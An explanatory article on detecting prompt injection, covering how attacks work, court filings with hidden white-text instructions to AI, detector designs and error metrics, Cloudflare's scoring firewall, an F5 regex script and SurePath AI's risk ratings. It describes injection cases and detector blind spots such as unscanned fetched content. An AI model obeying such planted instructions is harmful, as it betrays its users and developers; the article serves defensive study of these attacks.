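# Prompt injection detection: how prompts to language models are analysed, scored and filtered

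## Prompt injection and how detectors are judged

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. A language model is a program that continues text. Companies build these models into customer-service chats, e-mail assistants, coding tools and agents (systems in which the model can also act, such as by sending a message or running a program). A detector is a program that reads text and estimates whether it contains an attack. Most detectors give each text a score, and whoever runs the detector decides which scores to act on.

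### Several authors, one text

A prompt is the input to a language model. In a bare chat it is whatever the user types, but in a commercial application it usually has at least three parts. In a shop's support assistant, for example, the developer writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the customer normally doesn't see. It might tell the model to answer only questions about orders, stay polite and keep the discount codes private. The customer then types a question, and the application fetches retrieved content, which is material that may help with the answer, such as the returns policy or an earlier e-mail. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a likely next token, then another, until the answer is complete.

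A language model cannot reliably separate the developer's text from a stranger's. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model has no separate categories of "data" and "instruction", only the next token. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, made much the same point at a 2026 conference. Fogel added that the stakes have risen, because an injected agent can set off a chain of real actions, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Developers mark off the parts of a prompt, and model makers train their models to give some parts priority, but a model settles conflicts by learned heuristics, not hard constraints, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic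 Action* (2026). So it may treat a sentence in a web page as something to summarise or as an order to carry out.

The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on September 12, 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task when the passage to be translated contained a contrary instruction, even if the prompt warned of tricks in the passage. Willison based the name on SQL injection, an old attack on databases that exploits SQL, the language programs use to query them. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of commands, so a visitor who types SQL where a name should go can read or delete the data.

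Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. He soon added that one OpenAI model already took instructions and input in separate fields and was still open to attack, and in April 2023 he wrote that a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix that may never come. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can induce it to misuse.

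A detector has no boundary to check, so it must use the wording of a text, and sometimes context or the model's internal state, to estimate whether someone is attempting an attack. Because this is an estimate, some errors are unavoidable.

### What counts as an attack

In a direct injection, the person using the application types the attack into the prompt. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists two classic aims, goal hijacking, which turns the application to another task, and prompt leaking, which extracts its hidden instructions. An indirect injection is in material that the model reads, such as an e-mail, a web page or the result of a tool call, and the attacker may have no access to the application. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, credit Perez and Ribeiro with the first systematic study of prompt injection, and Greshake and colleagues with extending that work to indirect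 injection.

Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* describes a harmless case of indirect injection. A man put an instruction in his LinkedIn biography asking any language model to include a flan recipe in its messages to him. Recruiters' software read the biography, and he received recruiting e-mails containing flan recipes.

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion on July 24, 2026, that contained white text on a white background, telling any AI model that read the document to side with him. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while going through the docket on paper. The court warned the plaintiff, but he hid more messages in later filings, and on August 6 the judge took away his right to file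 electronically. Techdirt reported that the plaintiff had told the court he was auditing its AI systems. The judge said the court does not process documents with AI, according to Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026).

Spader looked to a Brazilian ruling of May 12, in which a labour court in Parauapebas fined lawyers about R$84,250, a tenth of the claim's value. Their petition contained white-on-white text asking any AI to contest it only superficially. Accounts differ on how the text was discovered. Sagin's commentary for the Mato Grosso bar association, *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, attributes the discovery to the court's own examination of the file. A Tom's Hardware headline, *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, attributes it to the court's AI. Both may be partly right, since Sagin also mentions that the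 ruling refers to Galileu, an AI system of the labour courts.

The trick relies on how software reads a PDF. A program that extracts the text layer collects every character, whatever its colour or size. Harris Beach Murtha says that optical character recognition, which reads a picture of the page, also picks up the hidden text. Sagin disagrees, and seems to be right, since white letters on a white background leave nothing in the picture to recognise. But he adds that most systems extract the text directly. No published account of either case describes a model that obeyed the hidden text, so the cases are evidence only of attempts. They still show why a detector has to inspect the extracted text, which may contain more than the visible page.

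A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its own safety rules. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, defines jailbreaks by their goal and target, and injections by how the attack works. Someone who gets a shop's assistant to recommend a competitor has performed an injection, because they have overridden the developer's instructions without breaking a safety rule. Using role-play to draw forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak, since there are no developer instructions to override. Others use the terms more loosely, and Cloudflare treats prompt injection as one method of jailbreaking. A single prompt can be both.

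Other prompts ask for something harmful without using any trick. A request for help with fraud, for example, contains no injection, so an injection detector that lets it through is arguably working correctly.

Products differ in which of these they catch. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) ran two of Meta's classifiers on the same collection of prompts. Llama Guard, built to recognise unsafe content, flagged 97.4% of the harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2, built to detect attacks on the model's instructions, flagged 36.7% of the harmful requests and 48.5% of the jailbreaks. A buyer who compared only the figures for harmful requests would pick the wrong product for jailbreaks. Researchers also classify the products differently. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) includes Prompt Guard 2 among fifteen prompt-injection detectors, while Shire and Kim group it with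 Llama Guard as a "broad-safety" system for comparison.

Most detectors estimate whether a text contains an injection, and *BASIS* (2026) points out that they do not estimate whether the model they protect would follow it. Some of the attacks they flag would have failed anyway.

### Four kinds of detector

Detection is one of two broad approaches. The other is prevention, where the developer rewrites the prompt to make injections less likely to work, for instance by putting delimiters around retrieved content or repeating the instructions after it. This is cheap, but *BASIS* notes that a hardened prompt gives no signal when it fails. A detector does at least produce a record that someone can act on. The common designs are:

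- Pattern rules search the text for known attack phrases and formats.
- Small trained classifiers are compact language models that learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts, and then score new text.
- LLM judges are general language models that receive the text along with a question, roughly "is this an attack?"
- Probes are small statistical models that read a larger model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

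Pattern rules are fast and rarely wrong about the phrases they contain, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that an attacker can get past them by swapping in synonyms. David C advises wariness of any defence that blocks known phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Traditional web application firewalls, which inspect each request to a web application, have a related difficulty. Cloudflare, which sells them, explains that prompt injections, unlike many older attacks, are not limited to commands in a programming language.

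Classifiers handle paraphrased attacks better, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that they raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about prompt injection, presumably because such questions share vocabulary with attacks.

Judges can take meaning into account, but they are slower than trained classifiers and need more computation. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) reports about 10 milliseconds for a trained classifier and about 1.5 seconds for a judge accessed over the internet. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that judges grasp nuance but require the computation of an extra model call. A judge can also use context. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the judge received the user's request and one tool output, and had to decide whether the output was trying to get the assistant to do something the user had not asked for. The classifiers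 in that test did not receive the user's request. But a judge is itself a language model reading hostile text, and that text can contain instructions addressed to the judge. Willison relayed an example of this as early as 2022.

Probes reuse computation the model already does, so they add little of their own, but the operator needs access to the model's internals. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the probe screens whatever an agent's tools return and sends suspicious items to a slower second check. Every false alarm then takes time and money, even if the second check clears it.

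A few methods fall outside these four. Known-answer detection, for example, gives a model a secret key along with the text and checks whether the key appears in the model's output.

### Counting the errors

In the simplest deployment, which Shire and Kim describe, a detector receives one piece of text before the model does and returns a score. The threshold is the score at which the system starts to act. If high scores mean danger (in some products, low scores do), the system blocks text at or above the threshold and forwards the rest. An attack that scores below the threshold is a false negative, and a harmless text that scores at or above it is a false positive. Shire and Kim point out that a block at this stage is final because the text never reaches the model, whereas a user whom the model itself refuses can sometimes rephrase. Other systems only record the alarm or send the text to a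 reviewer, which reduces the harm from a false positive but does not eliminate it.

Four measures come from counting these outcomes at one threshold:

- recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
- false-positive rate = harmless prompts flagged ÷ all harmless prompts
- precision = attacks flagged ÷ all prompts flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The miss rate is 100% minus recall, so 90% recall means a 10% miss rate. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is high only when both are high. All four metrics measure performance on a particular set of prompts, and good performance on them does not guarantee protection against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence.

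Recall alone is a poor measure of a detector, because flagging everything gives 100% recall. *Passing the Test You Trained On* excluded two published detectors because they flagged every harmless passage taken from README files, the documents that introduce a software project. The trade-off is usually less extreme. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four wordings of the question given to an LLM judge on 10,054 prompts. The wording with the lowest recall on indirect injections caught 11% of them and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts, while the one with the highest caught 93% and flagged 18.9%.

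When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 90 attacks, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so precision is about 8%.

The reason is that the 1% applies to a group 999 times as large as the attacks. Better recall hardly helps, as a few variations on the same traffic show:

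| Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | about 100 | 41% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Catching every attack would raise precision by one percentage point, while cutting false positives to a tenth would raise it by almost forty. The one-in-a-thousand share of attacks is only an illustration, and precision would be higher in an application under heavy attack. Still, Shire and Kim cite Jacob and colleagues for the general argument that a very low false-positive rate is a primary requirement because harmless traffic far outnumbers attacks.

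Test sets often hide this problem because they contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same detector catches 900 attacks and raises 10 false alarms, which gives a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. On the 100,000 prompts above, its F1 is only 0.15, although its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged. Plain accuracy is also misleading when attacks are rare. The detector classifies 99% of the 100,000 prompts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

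AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that the detector scores a random attack as more dangerous than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the share of attacks, which makes it useful for comparing detectors across test sets. But it averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. For example, a detector that ranks 1% of harmless prompts above every attack and the other 99% below every attack has an AUROC of 0.99, yet it catches no attacks at any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under 1%.

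A high AUROC can also come from how the test was assembled. Kale and Vishwanath found that, in the standard evaluation of injection probes, the position of a text in the conversation and the lengths of the texts were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without a probe. Across six open models, probes trained in the standard way flagged between 41% and 80% of conversations that contained no injection at the default threshold.

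Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator needs to know. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of harmless prompts, say 1%, and then reports the share of attacks it catches at that threshold. Different designs can then be compared at the same false-positive rate. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while an LLM judge caught 46.0% at the same rate. At those rates, the probe would catch 68 attacks in the example traffic above but raise about 3,500 false alarms.

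The fixed false-alarm rate holds only for harmless prompts like those the tester used to set the threshold. If an application's users write differently, or ask about security more often, the same threshold can produce several times as many false alarms. A good result on this measure also doesn't show that a detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities closely match how often it is right. A detector can rank prompts well and still assign a probability of 0.99 to alarms that are often wrong.

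## Cloudflare's firewall for LLM prompts

AI Security for Apps, part of Cloudflare's web application firewall, gives each incoming prompt an injection score from 1 to 99 and lets the customer decide how to handle the prompt. Cloudflare acts as a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests for a website and passes them on, so it can inspect prompts before they reach the application. Cloudflare estimates in *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) that its network handles traffic from roughly 20% of the web.

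Molteni presented the product in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* in March 2024, when the prompt scoring was still under development. The open beta of March 2025 could find language-model applications and detect personal data in prompts, but Cloudflare (2025) left injection detection for a later version. The product became generally available on March 11, 2026. The injection score is a paid add-on for Enterprise customers, according to the overview in Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*. The product protects applications that a company offers to others, and Cloudflare has a separate tool for monitoring employees' prompts.

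Suppose the shop from the earlier example puts its support assistant behind Cloudflare. When a customer types a question, the browser sends it as JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields, and Cloudflare receives the request before the shop's server does.

### Finding the endpoints

Cloudflare has to know which addresses on a site lead to a language model. These addresses are called LLM endpoints, and a large company may not have a complete list of them.

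To find LLM endpoints, Cloudflare first searched its request logs for a common address path that the big model providers use, but it found only a few matches. Many applications use their own paths, and some, such as a product search or a property valuation tool, have no chat window at all. Cloudflare then looked for server-sent events, a format in which a server sends its answer piece by piece. This found more endpoints but missed the majority, which reply in ordinary JSON.

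Response speed was more useful for telling LLM endpoints from others. Most LLM endpoints take more than one second to respond, while most other endpoints take less. Dividing response size by response time gives an effective bitrate, which separated the two groups even though size alone did not. By this measure, 80% of LLM endpoints were slower than 4 KB/s.

However, roughly 3% of all the responses Cloudflare saw were also that slow, and the company doubted that language models had produced them all. This is the rare-event problem again. If language models produced one response in a thousand (an invented figure), and 80% of those were slow, they would account for fewer than 3 in 100 of the slow responses. Cloudflare found that other slow responses came from device health checks, invoice and QR code generators, and endpoints using GraphQL, a language for requesting data. It filtered out these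 patterns, along with endpoints whose response sizes hardly varied, since documents built from a template, such as invoices, vary less in size than conversations.

Cloudflare labelled the remaining endpoints, about 30,000 of them, "cf-llm". It called the result satisfying but did not report how many of them used a language model or how many others that did it had missed. The method has since grown to include hundreds of heuristics, some proprietary, according to Cloudflare's February 2026 product brief, *AI Security for Apps*.

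Cloudflare identifies endpoints by their behaviour, so it requires sufficient valid traffic before it will identify one. The shop's assistant may therefore have no label on its first day, although the shop can add one by hand. Cloudflare's documents differ on what happens after discovery. *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* describes automatic labelling, after which the detections run on the endpoint. According to the setup guide, *Get started with AI Security for Apps*, customers must save the endpoint and add the label themselves before scanning starts. Customers may therefore want to check that the label is there.

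### From the request to the rule

Cloudflare has to find the prompt in the request's JSON, which may also hold a session number, a language setting and the customer's name. Different applications store the prompt in different places. OpenAI's chat format keeps it in a list of messages, Anthropic's batch format nests the same list two levels deeper, and a valuation tool might put it in a field for the description of a house. Cloudflare recognises the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several other providers.

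If the shop's format matches none of the known ones, Cloudflare scans the whole body of the request. This avoids missing the prompt but can produce false positives, because the detectors also scan fields that never reach the model. The company's example is a customer-name field that sets off the personal-data detector. It gives no such example for injections, though a detector that scans unrelated text along with the prompt is scoring something slightly different from the prompt alone. In March 2026 Cloudflare promised that customers would "soon" be able to specify where their prompt is. Cloudflare's *Token counting* describes only the known formats and the whole-body fallback.

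Next, a small program on Cloudflare's network sends the prompt to several detectors at once. According to Radwan and Deschamps in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, the delay depends on the slowest detector, not on the number of detectors. If three detectors took 50, 100 and 400 milliseconds, they would take 550 milliseconds to run in turn but 400 to run together. Each analysis has a two-second limit, after which Cloudflare proceeds with whatever detections have finished.

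Cloudflare detects personal data with Presidio, an open-source framework, and unsafe topics with Llama Guard 3, a version of the Meta classifier described earlier. It has not named the model behind the injection score, and says only that each detection uses language models specific to the threat.

Cloudflare puts the results into fields attached to the request, whether or not the customer has written any rules. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists eight, including the injection score, an estimated token count and the categories of personal data in the prompt. An injection score of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*. Since 100 is at the safe end of the scale, a rule that blocks scores below 20 will let an unscored request through. An operator who wants to know about such requests needs a second rule that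 logs the value 100.

The firewall then compares the fields with the customer's rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, such as logging the request or blocking it. The score alone never blocks a request, so a request that no rule stops goes on to the shop's server.

Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* explains that when the firewall blocks a prompt, the response goes back to the application, which decides what to show the user. The default block page is HTML, which may break a chat interface that expects JSON. Customers can have the firewall return a custom JSON message instead, and Cloudflare recommends a fallback message in any case.

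### Bands and thresholds

Low injection scores mean danger. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* divides the scale into three bands:

- 1–19: high likelihood of injection, because the prompt strongly resembles known injection patterns
- 20–49: moderate likelihood, because the prompt has some features of an injection
- 50–99: low likelihood, because the prompt looks normal

The company prefers a score to a yes-or-no answer because some prompts are ambiguous. A request for creative writing, for example, can resemble an attack. Customers choose their own threshold, and most of the documented examples use one of these four:

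| Rule applies to scores | Cloudflare's advice | Part of the scale it covers |
|---|---|---|
| below 20 | "Conservative": blocks only high-confidence attempts, may miss subtler ones | the high band |
| below 30 | "Moderate": a good balance for most applications | the high band and a third of the moderate band |
| below 40 | Challenge instead of blocking; also the starting point for logging | the high band and two thirds of the moderate band |
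| below 50 | "Strict": stops more attacks and more legitimate prompts | the high and moderate bands |

"Conservative" here means reluctant to block. Lower scores indicate greater danger, and the rules match scores below the threshold, so raising the threshold makes the firewall stricter.

The challenge in the third row makes the browser or its user pass a check rather than refusing the request outright. This suits a web page better than a chat window that sends requests in the background, because a challenge page can disrupt the interface in the same way as the default block page.

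Cloudflare describes the score as a likelihood, but it has not published a table that converts scores into probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether even half of the prompts that score 10 are attacks. The reference architecture goes further than the detection page and treats any score below 20 as an attack. That seems too strong for an application with few attackers. In the earlier traffic example, about 92% of the alarms were false. It is safer to read the bands as a ranking, in which a prompt that scores 10 looks more like an attack than one that scores 40.

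### Adding the bot score

One of the documented rules blocks a request only if two conditions hold. The injection score must be below 30, and the bot score must be below 20:

`cf.llm.prompt.injection_score lt 30 and cf.bot_management.score lt 20`

The bot score is Cloudflare's estimate of whether a person or a program sent the request. As with the injection score, a lower number means a more suspicious request. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* defines a score of 1 as definitely automated and scores from 2 to 29 as likely automated, so the rule covers the first group and most of the second.

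Suppose a student asks the shop's assistant how prompt injection works, and the question gets an injection score of 25. The student is using an ordinary browser and has a bot score of 80, so the rule lets the question through. If a script with a bot score of 5 sends the same text, the firewall blocks it. Cloudflare expects combining the two scores to reduce false positives, because it considers an apparent injection from an automated source a strong sign of a real attack.

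The company gives no figures for the gain, which depends on how many of the caught attacks and false alarms are automated. As an invented example, suppose that the injection condition alone catches 90 of the 100 attacks in the earlier traffic of 100,000 prompts and raises 999 false alarms. If 60% of the caught attacks are automated but only 5% of the false alarms are, the combined rule blocks 54 attacks and about 50 harmless prompts. Precision rises from 8% to 52%, while recall falls from 90% to 54%. The combined rule no longer stops attacks that people type by hand, which is how direct injection is usually pictured.

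Adding the bot score can also lower precision. Some applications mostly serve other companies' software, so their harmless requests are automated too. If legitimate programs caused 90% of the false alarms, the combined rule would block about 899 harmless prompts along with its 54 attacks, and precision would drop to about 6%, lower than without the bot score. The combined rule improves precision only when flagged attacks are more likely to be automated than flagged harmless prompts.

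Cloudflare also documents a narrower rule that matches requests with an injection score below 25, a bot score below 10 and an origin outside the customer's country. It says that combining these conditions "significantly reduces false positives", but again gives no figure. Other example rules combine the injection score with the presence of personal data or the length of the prompt. These rules can use a looser injection threshold because the second condition removes some of the false alarms. One matches prompts of more than 3,000 tokens with any injection score below 50.

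The firewall also allows a strict rule for the clearest cases alongside the combined one, such as blocking every prompt that scores below 20, regardless of who sent it. This would catch some of the hand-typed attacks that the combined rule misses, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### From logging to blocking

Cloudflare advises customers to log suspicious prompts before they start blocking them. The shop would start with a rule that logs every prompt scoring below 40, then review what the rule catches. If it catches many legitimate prompts, the shop lowers the threshold, to 25 for example. If attacks are getting through, the shop raises the threshold, perhaps to 50. Once satisfied with the results, the shop changes the rule's action from logging to blocking.

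The shop needs the text of the prompts for its review, but an ordinary custom rule records only details about the request. To save the text, the shop has to turn on log mode, a ready-made set of three rules described in Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode*. These rules save the entire request body when Cloudflare detects personal data, an unsafe topic or an injection. They have no adjustable score, and Cloudflare does not specify which score counts as an injection. If the cut-off is 20, log mode will not save a prompt that scores 30 unless it triggers one of the other two rules. But the shop would need to read prompts in this moderate band to choose between a threshold of 20 and one of 40.

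False positives are also easier to find in the logs than missed attacks. An attack that scores 70 triggers none of the rules, so nobody reviewing the alarms will see it. The advice is to raise the threshold if attacks get through, but the shop has to learn of those attacks some other way, such as from a complaint or a strange reply. Neither mode records the model's responses, so the logs cannot show whether an attack that was only logged worked.

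Saved prompts may contain names, card numbers or medical details, so Cloudflare encrypts them with a public key that the customer supplies. The customer keeps the matching private key, which is needed to decrypt them. Cloudflare's *Log the payload of matched rules* explains that the customer can decrypt an entry in the browser or with a command-line tool. Only an administrator with the highest level of access can turn on this logging.

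The encryption is meant to prevent any Cloudflare employee from reading the saved text, according to Cloudflare's *Encrypting your WAF Payloads with Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE)*. It protects only the log, since Cloudflare has to read the live request to score it. Anyone at the shop with the private key can still read the saved messages, which is a reason to save no more of them than the tuning requires.

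After tuning, customers can turn log mode off or leave it on for monitoring. Cloudflare recommends that they keep reviewing the events and adjust the thresholds as their traffic changes. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, customers can now also manage AI Security for Apps with Terraform, a tool that keeps a system's configuration in text files. A team can then review a new threshold like any other code change.

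### Can a regular expression detect an injection?

Traditional firewalls rely heavily on regular expressions (regexes), which are compact descriptions of text patterns, such as four groups of four digits. Cloudflare says "you can't write a regex to identify and block a prompt injection attack", because users can phrase an attack in too many ways.

In Cloudflare's webinar *Practical Tips for Securing Public-Facing AI Apps and Cutting Through the Noise*, a speaker from the company's product marketing team said that beta customers were seeing many attempts in which the user claims a professional reason, such as research, for asking how a system handles sensitive information. No fixed phrase would match all of these claims. A looser pattern might catch more of them, but it would also flag real researchers who ask similar questions.

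People still write regexes for this purpose. Injeyan's *LLM Prompt Injection Detection & Enforcement* is a script posted in the user community of F5, a company that sells application-delivery and security equipment. The script runs on F5's BIG-IP system, where it finds calls to language models by their address, reads each message and adds up points. It adds 30 to 35 points for each match with a pattern in the highest tier, 20 to 25 for the middle tier and 10 to 15 for the lowest. It also adds points for phrases that try to redefine the model's role, signs of encoding or hidden characters, and unusually long messages. A high total indicates danger, the reverse of Cloudflare's scale.

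The script acts when the total exceeds 40, a threshold the operator can change. It can block the request, delete the matching text and forward the rest, or only log the event. No single pattern is worth more than 35 points, so one match in a short message is not enough. This should prevent some false alarms, but not all. For example, a novelist might paste in a chapter of more than 3,000 characters. The length adds 10 points, a match with the pattern for fictional framing adds 20, and one of the role phrases, several of which are common in ordinary requests, adds another 20. The total of 50 is enough for the script to block the chapter.

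The novelist's complaint would at least be easy to investigate, because the script names every pattern that matched. The operator can then change a weight or remove a phrase without editing the program. Cloudflare's customers receive a number with no explanation and can only move the threshold or add conditions. The script also doesn't need a second model or send the prompt to an outside detection service.

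It has the weakness Cloudflare describes, because an attack worded differently or written in another language may match none of the script's 35 weighted patterns and few dozen fixed phrases. Someone also has to keep the lists up to date. A model that has learned from many attacks can in principle recognise a new wording of an old idea. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) describes the company's method as scoring how closely a prompt resembles an actual attack instead of comparing it with a list. An attack unlike anything the model has learned from could still receive a harmless score.

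Cloudflare's statement is too strong if read literally, since a regex can identify the attacks it describes. But it is a reasonable warning against relying on regexes alone, and it agrees with what *Beyond Pattern Matching* and David C concluded about blocked phrases. Cloudflare's own firewall still starts by dropping web requests that match a known-bad pattern, which leaves the more specialised layers with less to examine.

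Neither source can settle how much better a model does than regexes, because Cloudflare sells the model-based alternative and Injeyan published no test results. Injeyan's script also looks like a prototype. Injeyan credits "vibe-coding" (writing code largely by prompting an AI), and the script's comments conflict on the format of the pattern lists. An operator would want to test the script in its logging mode before letting it block anything.

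### What the firewall does not inspect

Cloudflare scans only requests whose content type is JSON. That covers most chat interfaces, but not prompts submitted through an ordinary web form or documents uploaded as files. The court filings with white text in the previous section were PDF files, which this detector would not scan if someone uploaded them to an assistant in the usual way.

A larger gap is that the firewall inspects only requests on their way from the visitor to the application. If the shop's assistant then fetches an e-mail or a web page to help it answer, that material arrives by another route, after Cloudflare has scored the request. The customer's question may be harmless and score 95 while the fetched page contains the attack. The product therefore mainly addresses direct injection, and an agent that reads a lot of outside material needs some other check on what it reads.

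The gap depends on how the system is set up. If a company's application calls its self-hosted model through Cloudflare, the request may contain the fetched material as well as the question, and the detector can scan both. The F5 script is designed for traffic to the model's interface, so it could also inspect text that the application has added. In such a setup, however, the company's own server sends every request, so a bot score reveals little about the person who typed the question.

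The injection detector doesn't examine the model's replies. Molteni's 2024 announcement had a heading for "prompt and response validation", and Radwan and Deschamps still listed response handling as a major part of the roadmap in August 2025. An older feature of the firewall can find card numbers and similar sensitive data in a reply, but it doesn't look for signs that an injection has succeeded. For a record of the replies, Cloudflare refers customers to AI Gateway, a separate product that handles an application's calls to model providers.

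Newfold Digital, an early customer that operates the web-hosting brands Bluehost and HostGator, appears to have a suitably limited role in mind for the product. Rick Radinger of Newfold said that most of the company's teams were adding their own safeguards but that gaps were inevitable. He looked forward to using Cloudflare's product as a "fail-safe", according to Cloudflare.

It is unknown how often the fail-safe would work, because Cloudflare has published no accuracy figures for the injection score, such as recall, false-positive rate or AUROC, in its announcements, documentation or product brief. Cloudflare says it tests its own defences continuously, partly by using frontier models as adaptive attackers, but it has not released results for prompt injection. Its claims about thresholds and combined rules are plausible, since the company sees a wide range of internet traffic, but nobody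 outside it can check them against published data.

Customers can measure some of the detector's accuracy themselves. They can check logged traffic to see how many of their alarms are false, the kind of over-blocking that Shire and Kim measured in other detectors. To estimate recall, they would also need to send a collection of known attacks through a test endpoint and count how many score below each threshold. The result would hold only for attacks like those in the collection, and only until Cloudflare changes the model.

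## How monitoring tools rate whole interactions

Cloudflare's firewall bases its injection score on a single request. Monitoring tools collect more, such as who sent the prompt, which service received it, what the model replied and what the same person asked earlier. They do so partly because some attacks aren't visible in any one prompt. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes Crescendo, a jailbreak that uses a series of individually innocuous requests. According to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), an agent's conversation may also include tool outputs and retrieved passages, any of which can carry part of the attack.

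Interaction analysis means reading a prompt together with its context, such as the user, the session, the model's reply and any tool calls. Risk analysis means combining detections and context into a rating that determines what happens to the prompt. Vendors share no standard for either term. Cisco calls similar work "prompt intelligence", while Microsoft (2026) has a playbook for "prompt abuse". In ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, administrators choose whether to log or block detected attacks, then select a severity level, whereas Trend Micro has no levels for prompt attacks and applies one action to all of them. A "medium" rating therefore can't be compared across products.

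Microsoft's playbook shows why context matters through a scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to a trusted news site. An attacker has put instructions in the link's fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign, which the browser does not send to the site. When the analyst asks an AI tool for a summary, the tool copies the whole address into its prompt, and the summary comes out slanted. The analyst typed nothing unsafe, and a firewall in front of the news site would never have received the fragment. Microsoft proposes logging the tool's activity and comparing it with the links and files involved. One outcome it lists is that hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries", but the scenario is an illustration, and Microsoft reports no test of the defence.

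### How SurePath AI calculates a rating

SurePath AI sells a proxy that sits between a company's employees and AI services such as ChatGPT. F5, the equipment company whose user community hosts Injeyan's script, announced in June 2026 that it was buying the firm (F5 (2026)). SurePath AI has published its rating method in unusual detail. The method gives the prompt and the reply separate overall ratings of Low, Medium or High.

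The rating of a prompt starts from four factors:

- Service risk depends on how the AI service handles data, including whether it trains models on what users submit.
- Safety risk is the higher of two detections, one for harmful content and one for prompt injection.
- Intent risk depends on the purpose of the request. A classifier assigns the request to a domain such as finance, law or engineering, and each domain has its own risk level.
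- Data sensitivity is the class of the most sensitive data in the prompt. E-mail addresses are "confidential", for example, and Social Security numbers are "critical".

SurePath AI then calculates two intermediate values. Interaction risk is the highest of the service, safety and intent risks. Data exposure impact starts at High for confidential or critical data, Medium for internal data and Low for anything else. It goes up one level if the service trains on user data, and another if the intent risk is High, though it can't exceed High. The two values then determine the overall rating, and they count equally:

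| Overall rating | When it applies |
|---|---|
| High | One value is High and the other is at least Medium |
| Medium | Both values are Medium, or one is High and the other Low |
| Low | Neither value is High and at least one is Low |

Suppose an employee pastes a supplier's e-mail into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The e-mail contains several staff addresses and hidden instructions for any AI that reads it. The company uses a low-risk service that doesn't train on its data, and the classifier labels the request general-purpose, a category with low intent risk.

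If the injection detector finds the hidden text, the safety risk is High, as in SurePath AI's example of a detected injection. That makes the interaction risk High. The addresses make the data exposure High as well, so the overall rating is High. If the detector misses the hidden text, the interaction risk is Low, and the addresses alone make the overall rating Medium.

SurePath AI does not explain how its detector decides that a text contains an injection, or when a detection would count as Medium instead of High. Everything after that step is simple enough to calculate by hand. Applying the published rules to variations on the example gives these ratings:

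| What the tool finds in the prompt | Low-risk service, no training on user data | Medium-risk service that trains on user data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Medium |
| An injection | Medium | High |
| E-mail addresses | Medium | High |
| An injection and e-mail addresses | High | High |
| A high-risk intent and nothing else | High | High |

With the safer service, SurePath AI gives an injection the same rating as a list of e-mail addresses. It gives a harmless question in a high-risk domain a higher rating, because it counts intent twice, once in the interaction risk and again in the data exposure. SurePath AI does not publish the risk level of each domain, but if finance were high-risk, an accountant's routine question would be rated higher than an injection.

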